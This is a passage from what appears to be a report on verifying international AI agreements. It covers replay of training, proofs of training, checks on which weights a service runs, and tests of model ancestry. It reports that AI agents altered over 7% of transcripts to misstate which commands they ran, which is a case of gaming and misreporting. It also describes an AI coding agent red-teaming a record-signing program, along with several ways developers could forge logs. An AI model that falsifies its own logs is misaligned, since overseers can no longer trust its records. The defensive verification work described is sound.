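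For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search, for any agent that had used the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

The investigators then tested the larger collection for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had missing parts, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

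The method worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An inspector could check a repository the same way by drawing job launches at random from signed hardware records or the cluster's schedule and asking for the commit that each job ran. The sample has to come from the record of what ran because the repository may leave some jobs out.

METR also estimates that agents had altered over 7% of the transcripts to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The alterations METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But the agents, not OpenAI, made them, so a developer can hand over a false log in good faith.

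Repeat visits let evaluators ask for material that they didn't know was missing the first time. They are also necessary because code changes. An evaluator who traces a job to its source in March learns little about the jobs running in June, and a developer that knows the inspections are over can switch to different code the next day. Visits would therefore work best on dates the developer can't predict, as with challenges to committed records. METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, but it needs the companies to invite it back. An agreement between rival states would have to give inspectors the right to return.

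## Check that the logs account for the weights

Even if the source code matches the program that ran, that program may not have produced the weights the developer hands over. To check, the inspecting party can repeat part of the training from the logs and see whether it gets the same weights.

### Replay between two checkpoints

A training step takes in the current weights, the optimiser state and a batch of data. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors on the batch into changes to the weights, and its state consists of figures carried over from earlier steps. Liu and Sharma write a step as a function:

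f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′).

Here θ is the weights, s is the optimiser state and d is the data, and primes mark the values after the step. Any random seed counts as part of s or d, so the same inputs should give the same outputs.

Replaying a training step gives the wrong weights if the checker lacks the optimiser state. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2.00, and its optimiser keeps a running total, m, of past gradients. (A gradient measures how fast the error rises as the weight increases.) At each step the optimiser multiplies m by 0.9, adds the new gradient and lowers the weight by a tenth of the result. If m is 1.00 and the new gradient is 0.50, m becomes 1.40 and the weight becomes 1.86. A checker with only the weight would have to start m at zero and would get 1.95, so an accurate log would look false. The developer therefore has to save and commit to the optimiser state along with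 the weights.

To replay interval 400 of the invented run, the sealed environment loads the checkpoint from the start of the interval, feeds the logged batches through the training code in order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The interval originally took 2.4 hours on 10,000 accelerators. A sealed cluster with 1,000 of the same accelerators would take a day to replay it, so 30 challenges would take a month and 300 would take most of a year. The cluster would also hold some of the developer's most valuable files. Scher and Thiergart describe computing infrastructure that both sides trust for this purpose as "a tall order".

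### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits for most of the numbers in training, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

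An accelerator divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of accelerator divide it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an image classifier trained on three types of Nvidia accelerator with the same software, data order and seed. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types ended with different weights and disagreed on some predictions, although overall accuracy stayed between 89.9% and 90.7%.

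One response is to tolerate small differences between the replayed checkpoint and the saved one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) measures the distance between them as a share of the distance that the weights moved during the interval. If the weights moved by 1.00 and the replay ends 0.01 from the saved checkpoint, the error is 1%. The inspecting party then sets a tolerance a little above the error that honest reruns produce. Any tolerance leaves a dishonest developer some room to alter the weights unnoticed.

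Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences instead. Their trainer computes each layer's output in high precision and then rounds it. Two accelerators nearly always round to the same value, because their results differ only in the last few digits. Occasionally the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded any value near a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice where its own would differ.

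With this log, every pairing of the three accelerator types produced identical weights, both for the classifier, which has 23 million parameters, and for GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million. Training took 20–40% longer and auditing took 30–70% longer. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. But at 512 tokens per step, training even a model as small as GPT-2 on ten trillion tokens would produce about 390 petabytes of logs. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged choices in each step, so a method that could predict which ones the auditor would need would save most of this space.

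Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. An auditor that has rerun the whole training can compare its own Merkle tree of checkpoints with the trainer's. Each comparison halves the range in which the two histories could have first diverged, so about ten comparisons find the first interval where they differ among 1,000, and a judge has to rerun only that interval.

A dishonest trainer that knew the auditor's hardware could manipulate the rounding log, choosing rounding directions that produce one of a limited set of slightly different models. All of these models would come from the correct data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that any would be unacceptable, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

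An inspecting party would not need the log if it used the same type of accelerator and repeated the operations in the same order. Fixing the order slows training and is harder in a large run, where thousands of machines combine their results and some drop out. A smaller cluster repeating the run would have to work through each machine's share in turn and add the results in the original order. Srivastava and colleagues did not test training across several machines.

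### From Proof-of-Learning to Proof-of-Training-Data

Replay first attracted attention as a way to settle who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) reasoned that the real owner would have a log of the training and a thief wouldn't. Their log contains regular checkpoints, the training settings, and a list and signature of the data in each batch. The verifier measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and replays only the largest updates from each pass through the data, because updates in real training tend to be small, while a forger who invents checkpoints has to include a large update somewhere.

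Jia and colleagues argued that producing a false log would take at least as much computation as the training itself, because working backwards from the finished weights takes no less computation than training. Other researchers then built false logs that passed the test with much less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that proving such a scheme secure would depend on unsolved problems in learning theory. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to false proofs that take little computation as a problem for future work.

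The forgeries exploited the slack in the scheme's tolerance and the choices that the scheme left to the trainer, such as the starting weights and the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with Proof-of-Training-Data, which removes most of these choices. They also took into account Shavit's earlier warning that a developer might spend more on a false log than on the training itself.

Their scheme requires the transcript to be faithful, meaning that the listed steps lead from each checkpoint to the next. The transcript must also be unique, meaning that the developer can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same weights. A transcript that started from the finished model could be faithful and still show nothing about how the model was trained.

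To tie the training run to one dataset, the developer hashes every item of data, then hashes all those values together with a 32-bit number of its choice. The result is the seed for the whole run, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed. If the developer later replaced a forbidden document with a harmless one in its declared dataset, the starting weights and data order computed from the new seed would not match the saved checkpoints.

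To test faithfulness, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. They score each item by subtracting the model's error on it from the model's average error on text it never trained on. The score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item, then gradually fades. The comparison text comes from the end of the shuffled order, so the developer can't pick it. Choi and colleagues calculate that the new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the original training if the inspecting party samples 1% of the data in each interval. The inspecting party can therefore test every interval and replay only the suspicious ones.

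They tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, with a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. Fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones lacked the expected jump in scores. When the transcript switched from one run to another, the model had no trace of the data from before the switch. The test could also tell an honest interval from one where the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data. In published models with up to a billion parameters, the effect was stronger in larger models, though it weakened towards the end of training.

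Extra data is harder to find, because the inspecting party can't test for text it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues increased the data in a single interval by 50% with ordinary text, or by 5% with computer code, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and replaying the interval confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals would go undetected, which is a serious gap for an agreement that bans a small, dangerous dataset.

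The scheme also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because it requires shuffling the data before training, and in reinforcement learning the model produces data as it trains. A verifier replaying the training can still treat the model's recorded attempts as ordinary data, and could use a separate replay to check that the model at that stage produced them.

### Code that writes in precomputed weights

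Even an exact replay shows only that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a case in which the "data" contains the next set of weights in disguise, and the "training" code copies them over the old ones. Every replay would match, although the real training took place elsewhere on other data.

The inspecting party therefore has to examine the update rule, the part of the code that changes the weights. The paper suggests requiring it to have the structure of ordinary gradient descent:

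Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights at step i, gᵢ is the gradient of the error on that step's batch, and u is a simple function, for instance one that fits in fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. That is about ten kilobytes, far too little to hold a two-terabyte checkpoint. Because u receives only gradients, anything hidden in the data can affect the weights only through the measured error. The sealed environment can calculate the gradients with its own routine instead of relying on the developer's.

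A contrived error measure could still pull the weights towards chosen values. The paper suggests sampling gradients from different batches to check that most of them aren't very similar. The AI verifier can also read the error measure and a sample of the data and judge whether they make sense for the declared purpose. Shuffling the data with a seed the developer can't control would help too, since weights hidden in the data would then arrive in the wrong order.

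According to the paper, this task is easier than the general problem of finding hidden behaviour in software. An ordinary security reviewer has to find any trick in a program, even one that works only on one rare input. Here the inputs are already in the log, so the reviewer only has to notice whether the code misbehaves on those. Even so, the paper says it is unclear which combination of restrictions would be enough to rule out false transcripts.

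### A record for every training step

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system from September 2026, captures the compiled code for a training step as a closed program with no other inputs, then hashes the program and measures its size, so that the developer can't hide training data inside it.

1. It records a compact summary of the weights (a sketch), a hash of the optimiser state and hashes of the data.
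2. After the step, it records the sketch and the state hash again.
3. It uses the record so far to generate a random number, which selects the step for replay with a probability of 1%.
4. If the step is selected, it runs the step again and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

The trainer can't tell whether a step will be replayed until it has committed to the step's result. The sketch at the end of each step must also match the sketch at the start of the next. This check covers every step, not just the 1% that are replayed, so the trainer can't make a hidden change between two recorded steps.

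The data hashes cover every sequence of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. An inspector can use them to check whether a particular passage was in the training data, and to get evidence that it wasn't. The comparison is exact, so it would miss a reworded copy.

The sketch takes weighted sums of the numbers in each row of the weights. For example, if a row is (2, 1) and the sketch multiplies the numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds them, the total is 2.0. Changing either number alone changes the total, so keeping it at 2.0 requires changing both in exactly the right proportion. Liu and Sharma prove that if a sketch takes *l* such sums of each row, a change that leaves all of them the same must alter at least *l* + 1 numbers in that row.

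They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of updates. For the largest model, split across two accelerators, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. When they replaced, added or removed training text, the detection rates closely matched their calculations. The system caught nearly all changes that involved enough text, according to earlier research, to corrupt a model's behaviour.

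If each false step has a 1% chance of exposure, the earlier sampling formula gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps, but only a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten. If the invented run had a million steps, with 1,000 in each interval, 300 false steps would make up just 0.03% of it, so a check that takes little compute would usually detect even that small a fraction. But to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, the system would have to replay about 26% of all steps.

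Checks that cover every step are therefore essential, and the continuity check is the most useful of them. It forces a dishonest trainer to make any change inside a recorded step, where replay can find it. It misses a single false step that replaces the whole model, because the sketches on either side of that step would still match its neighbours. Random replay would catch such a step only 1% of the time.

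Measuring how far the weights move at each step would help detect a replaced model, since replacement normally moves them much further than training does. Jia and colleagues replay the largest updates for a similar reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running tests that take little compute on every interval, because random sampling would rarely select the interval where two runs were joined. The sketches in Training Witnesses are hashed and don't reveal how far the weights moved, so an inspector would have to ask for that distance as an extra entry in each record.

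The 1% figure also depends on the sketch. During a replay, the system compares the sketches and the full optimiser state, but it compares only one weight directly. If a false update left the sketch and the optimiser state unchanged, the replay would expose it only if that weight was wrong. For example, if the update changed 21 weights out of 2 billion, the chance would be about one in 100 million, even if the system had selected that step for replay. Liu and Sharma's formal guarantee has to allow for this worst case, so it is far weaker than 1% per false step.

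Their experiments are more encouraging. They used an optimiser to search for harmful changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would leave its sketch intact, but the sketch still detected every change they plotted. In a separate test, the random changes that went undetected barely affected the model's output. A sealed environment with the complete checkpoints could avoid the problem by comparing all the weights.

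Training Witnesses makes no claims about the starting weights. A developer could start from a model that had already trained on forbidden data, then keep perfect records of harmless further training. The seed used by Choi and colleagues prevents this for a model trained from scratch. For a model that builds on another, Jia and colleagues also require a valid log for every earlier model in the chain. Each additional log could also be false. If one of three linked logs is false and an audit catches a false log 90% of the time, the inspecting party must audit all three to have a 90% chance of catching it.

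Restarts are another practical problem. A trainer could abandon a run whenever a replay was about to expose a false step, so Liu and Sharma treat an abandoned run as a failed one. Large clusters break down too often for this rule. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for a bigger site, the hypothetical run's 10,000 accelerators would have nearly five failures a day. An agreement would have to let the developer resume from the last checkpoint, while keeping the records from before each failure open to challenge.

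### The program that signs the records

All these detection rates assume that the trainer can't forge the program that selects, replays and signs the steps, even though that program runs in the same Python environment as the trainer's code. Before each call, the program checks that nobody has altered its functions, and it rejects certain risky operations. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as "best-effort".

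In the only reported attempt to break it, an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 spent eight hours trying to produce a valid record of a run with undeclared data, and failed. Liu and Sharma say they didn't carry out a full professional security audit. One agent's failure in eight hours is weak evidence about what a state could do with many stronger agents and several months. If a state succeeded, it could sign any history it liked, and the chance of detecting 300 false steps would fall from 95% to zero.

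The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure link to the signing program, such as a system that generates a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly. For speed, the working version hides its keys in scrambled code instead, so the 1.19 figure from the speed tests applies to a less secure version than the one the proof covers.

Rival states could include the step records in each interval's root and move the checking to the sealed environment, with the inspecting party choosing which intervals to replay. A forged signing program would then help the developer very little, since a false record would still have to match a replay that the developer didn't control. The sketches would still help locate faults, because if a replayed interval ended at the wrong checkpoint, the first mismatched sketch would show the step where the two histories diverged.

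### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, instead of a sealed cluster, to show that it carried out each training step correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that such a proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

The proofs differ in what they cover. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for deep learning, proves that the calculations in each update, including the gradients, are correct. Kaizen (2024) does this for a small image model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects a released model to its public starting weights, a committed dataset, the selection of batches and every update. It covers only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. VeriLoRA proves single steps of the same kind of fine-tuning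 for much larger models.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. An unusually good score on a forbidden document would suggest that the model had trained on it. But the proof doesn't cover the training itself, so two models trained in completely different ways could both pass.

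| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Reported time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | The calculations in each update | 10 million parameters | Under a second per update |
| Kaizen | Each training step of an image model | 10 million parameters | 15 or 22 minutes per step, in different accounts |
| Akgül and colleagues | Starting weights, data, batch selection and updates | Not given; fine-tuning only | 17–31 seconds per step |
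| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds per test, for the main operations |

These times come from different hardware and security settings, so they aren't directly comparable. Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the invented run, proving every step on the original machines would take around 270 years. It could take even longer, because ordinary training changes all of the weights. Memory is another obstacle. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on one accelerator, but fitted on another with 80.

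Sampling would greatly reduce the computing needed for proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen parts of the training. For the invented run, if proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, proving 300 of the million steps would take 30% of the original computing. This would have a 95% chance of exposing a run in which 1% of the steps were false. Replaying 300 of the 1,000 intervals would take about as much computing but check far more of the run.

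The proofs generally use whole numbers or fixed-point numbers instead of the floating-point arithmetic that accelerators normally use, so a developer would have to either train in that format or prove something about a slightly different calculation. The proofs also don't hide the training method, because anyone checking them has to know which algorithm they cover. Developers often regard their methods as trade secrets, but an AI verifier in a sealed environment could examine the method without revealing it to the other side.

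### A valid transcript and a second run

Replay, step records and cryptographic proofs all link one set of weights to one training history, so none of them rules out an undeclared second run. A model from such a run could have generated some of the declared model's training data. The transcript would then contain that text but no record of the undeclared run.

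## Check that the weights shown are the weights in use

A developer can submit a model with a complete and accurate training history while its servers run a different one. Every check on the submitted weights may pass, but the verdict doesn't apply to the model in use. The model in use might be the submitted one with further training, or a stronger one that only the developer's own staff can use. Cankaya's example treaty rules would allow only approved models to run, even for internal use.

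### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its announcement cited a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. But the model on LMArena was an unreleased variant, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which tended to write longer, chattier answers with many emojis.

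Meta had described the scored model as an experimental chat version in its announcement, so it hadn't completely hidden the difference. A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta tries out many custom variants and had optimised this one for chat. In response, LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the variant to appeal to human voters. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking.

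Both sets of weights were genuine, but the score came from only one of them. Publishing a hash of the tested weights with the score would have exposed the mismatch, because the downloadable files would have had a different hash. Users noticed anyway because they could run the released model and compare its answers with those on LMArena, but an inspecting party can't make that comparison when the weights are secret.

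### Replay of captured requests

A sealed environment can check which weights produced an answer by producing the answer again.

1. The developer commits to every set of weights that it intends to run, in the exact format that its servers load. A compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so it needs its own commitment.
2. The inspecting party challenges captured requests and answers at random. For each one, the developer supplies the plaintext, settings and random seed, and names the weights that it used.
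3. After the usual hash checks, the environment runs each request on the named weights and compares the result with the captured answer.

Any safety evaluation has to use weights with the same hashes, which connects the evaluated model to the traffic.

An unapproved model that only staff use might answer very few requests. If it answered one in 10,000, the inspecting party would need 30,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of including one of its answers. Sampling staff traffic separately would work better, if that traffic crosses its own tap. Requests that AI agents make inside the data centre may not cross any tap, so the inspecting party would have to rely on signed records of the weights each machine loaded to cover them.

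The developer also has to fix the random seed before the model answers. Otherwise it could take a one-word answer from a forbidden model and search for a seed that makes the approved model give the same word. If the approved model gives that word 1% of the time, the search would take about 100 attempts. Long answers are much harder to match this way. The two sides could prevent this by calculating each seed from the request and a secret number the developer committed to in advance.

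### How DiFR tolerates rounding differences

Even a replay with the same weights can produce a different answer. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which an accelerator adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes a token, which changes the rest of the answer.

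DiFR avoids the second problem by checking each token separately, given the recorded text before it. A language model gives every possible next token a score. To choose one at random, most software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the seed can recalculate the totals and measure how far the recorded token fell short:

gap = highest total − total for the recorded token.

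Suppose the checker's totals are 2.50 for "cat", 2.49 for "dog" and 0.70 for "stone". If the recorded token is "cat", the gap is zero. If it is "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it is "stone", the gap is 1.80, and a different model or different settings probably produced the token.

In honest replays, over 98% of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues average the gap over many tokens, limit the influence of extreme values, and compare the result with honest runs on several hardware setups. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the table gives the results for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is the chance that a sample from the altered setup looks more suspicious than an honest sample, so guessing would score 50%.

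| Undeclared change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random seed | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Weights compressed from 16 bits each to 4 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 83% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | 53% | 62% | 77% |

When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change too.

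None of these changes replaced the model with another. An unrelated model's outputs would normally differ from the record much more often than a compressed copy's do, so DiFR should detect it sooner. It is less clear how many tokens the method would need to detect light extra training. The figures also depend on the whole sample coming from one setup. If an unapproved model answers one request in 100, it will have little effect on the average, so the checker has to judge each answer separately.

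A variant called Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly from only two tokens. The provider saves a compressed copy of the model's internal values (activations) for each token, and the checker compares them with its own. But matching activations show only that the approved model could have processed the text. A developer could take an answer written by a forbidden model, run it through the approved one and save those activations. Verifying an agreement about which model is in use therefore requires the seed-based check, which the activation check can supplement.

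The seed-based check adds no work for the provider during normal service. The checker can process a finished answer in one pass, typically three to five times as fast as the model wrote it. The checker needs the weights and the exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the check with speculative decoding, a common method in which a smaller model drafts text to speed up a larger one.

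They also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with random sampling turned off. Groq's answers stayed close to the reference model's. Cerebras's and DeepInfra's diverged further, apparently in part because both used an older template to format conversations. An inspector who saw only the scores might have suspected those two of running a different model.

### Bit-exact replay

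*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, argues that checkers usually don't need to allow for rounding differences. He ran unmodified versions of two popular model-serving programs on several types of Nvidia accelerator and found that repeated runs matched exactly if he kept the right conditions the same. A developer would have to record five things.

| Record | Why the answer depends on it |
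|---|---|
| The type of accelerator | Each design adds numbers in its own fixed order |
| The exact weights, in the format in use | Compression changes their values |
| How the developer divided the model among accelerators, for reading prompts and for writing answers | The accelerators combine partial sums differently |
| Software versions and any custom routines | A new version may choose a different order of addition |
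| The number of requests in the batch at each step | This changes the shape of the calculation |

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If a server reads some prompts while writing answers to others, the record also needs each request's length and status. The content of the other requests never affected the result.

These five items cover only rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists everything else that an exact replay depends on, including the prompt template, the state of any cached computation, the order of requests and the state of the random-number generator. It cautions that even a complete list doesn't guarantee a match.

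Some routines for compressed weights give results that vary from run to run, because parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one routine for compressed weights and identical results with another. An agreement could require routines that give identical results.

Exact replay can also expose unreported requests that a developer added to a batch, because the larger batch could change the rounding of the declared answers. But this change in rounding disappeared when the model read prompts longer than roughly 4,000 tokens, and it was too small to detect when Cankaya replayed the work on a different type of accelerator. Replay across accelerator types could still reveal a different compression format, which produced more than 20 times the usual difference between the two types.

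An inspecting party may not own or trust the kind of accelerator the developer uses. Cankaya therefore wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates an accelerator's rounding. For one part of Qwen3-4B, a small model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values he compared. It failed on some very short inputs on the H100, for which Nvidia's software switches to a proprietary routine. He checked the complete model only on inputs of up to 250 tokens. The program doesn't yet cover training, accelerators from manufacturers other than Nvidia, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as most leading models do.

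Random sampling keeps the cost low. Suppose the inspecting party checks 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, replay takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8×10¹⁸ operations.

Cankaya calculates that three high-end server processors could do this in a day, or at least 30 processors including the overhead of imitating an accelerator. The sample would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported 0.1% of its conversations.

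Developers could also use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Estimates of the slowdown vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says the original version from Thinking Machines Lab cut the number of tokens served by about 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%, while Cankaya puts the original loss at about 20%. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own version. *BlockLock* (2026) gets the same effect by keeping the shape of every batch fixed. With software of this kind, the developer doesn't have to record batch sizes, but the verifier can no longer use the answers to detect unreported requests.

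A cryptographic proof could replace the replay, though it would take much longer to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one proof for Llama 2 70B took 13.9 hours to create and 46 seconds to check, and the check didn't require access to the weights. The proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 parts. If one part were false, a random choice of five would have about a 3% chance of including it.

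### Tests that see only the answers

An inspecting party without taps or seeds can still send requests to a public service and study the replies. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction could make several models give a false name, and that models rarely gave their own size correctly. They also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

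Statistical tests work better because they compare many answers with those of a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both the service and the trusted copy. If answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the service is probably running something else. In the summer of 2024, they found such differences in 11 of 31 services offering Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1.

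A service could recognise repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. So in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts once each. For each prompt, the trusted copy generates 100 answers, and the test ranks the service's answer among them using the trusted copy's predictions. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. The test detected other models, hidden instructions that remove safety limits, and copies with a little extra training, but it missed most 8-bit copies.

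Honest services also differ in their settings, which these tests can mistake for a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. It first adjusts for a temperature that fits the whole set of answers, since an honest change in settings tends to shift all of them. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. With 200 requests, it raises an alarm at six to nine such answers, depending on the model and the type of request.

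Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When another model secretly wrote 10% of the answers, the median detection rate across 16 combinations was 99%. They also adapted the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, and recalibrated them to accept the same range of honest settings. Those tests then detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

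The exception matters for AI agreements because the unapproved model may be closely related to the approved one. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the older model produced a quarter of the answers and the auditors sent 400 requests.

| Test | Requests to the service | What it can detect | Main weakness |
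|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Compressed, watermarked, retrained or replaced models | Repeated prompts are easy to recognise |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | Retrained or replaced models and hidden instructions | Misses most 8-bit copies |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | A different model behind 10% of answers | Can miss a close predecessor |
| Wimbauer and colleagues | From 113, with random choice off | The serving software and type of accelerator | Has to know the model already |

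The last row describes a different kind of test, which assumes that the model is known and uses rounding differences to identify the software and hardware running it. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) built 30 combinations of software and accelerator and sent each one prompts on which a tiny difference could change the reply, such as finely balanced yes-or-no questions. With random sampling switched off, they identified every component correctly. With it on, and 50 replies to each prompt, they identified the main serving program 76–80% of the time and the accelerator type 58–78% of the time. An inspecting party could use this test to check a log of which hardware served the public, but it would need its own copy of each likely combination for comparison.

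*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper fingerprint of the model itself. When asked to choose at random, language models give some answers more often than others, and these answers differ between models. Single-token replies can therefore suggest which model family is behind a service.

Alarms from these tests need a follow-up, because a change in settings can trigger them even when the model is the same. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time, but it flagged the same model 61% of the time after a change in how much reasoning it did before answering. A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, says that passing the test by Gao and colleagues doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because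 the test covers only the sampled answers.

Most of these tests require the claimed weights for comparison, which a developer won't give to a rival. The sealed environment could hold the weights and run the test on answers the inspecting party has collected. None of the tests work on a model the inspecting party can't query, so checking internal use still requires replaying captured traffic.

### Whether one model descends from another

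A developer may say that its submitted weights are new, or that it made them by further training a declared base model. If the training transcript is incomplete or in doubt, the weights can provide evidence about either claim.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checks whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The internal units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. Two models with separate starts should therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. The test shuffles one model's units many times and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that the original order matches better than all of 99 shuffled versions.

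Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair, even after extensive further training. A developer could defeat the basic version by shuffling a model's units. The researchers therefore designed another version that first matches units between the two models by comparing how they respond to the same text. This version still works after such changes and can find individual parts of one model that were copied from another, but it no longer gives an exact probability of error.

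Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces of the order of the training data. Models memorize text from late in training better than text from early on, an effect Choi and colleagues also used to test training transcripts. If the base model's developer shuffled its data randomly, an unrelated model should not predict the later text any better, so a model that does is probably a descendant. The team tested more than 40 models that had been further trained from Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong pattern arising by accident was around one in 100 million or less.

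This method needs only the probabilities that the suspected descendant gives to the base model's training text, so it can work through an interface. It can also work from text that the descendant has already written. A few hundred tokens may be enough if the checker can rerun the last part of the base model's training with the data in a different order. Without that retraining, the method needs several hundred thousand tokens. In a sealed environment, the committed transcript of a declared base model would supply the data order.

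These tests are better at confirming a declared ancestor than at proving that a model is new. A model trained to copy another model's answers can start from its own random weights, and the test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues would classify it as independent. To rule out an ancestor, the checker also needs that ancestor's weights or training data, which a developer hiding an earlier model would not supply.

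## Look for work missing from the records

If a developer has hidden an earlier model, that model was trained on some group of chips. The evidence needed depends on whether the inspecting party knows about those chips.

### Known and unknown machines

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides verification into four claims that an inspecting party has to check.

- The declared work happened as the developer described it.
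- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no large-scale undeclared work.
- No hidden data centre exists that could break the rules, and nor does any large, scattered collection of chips.

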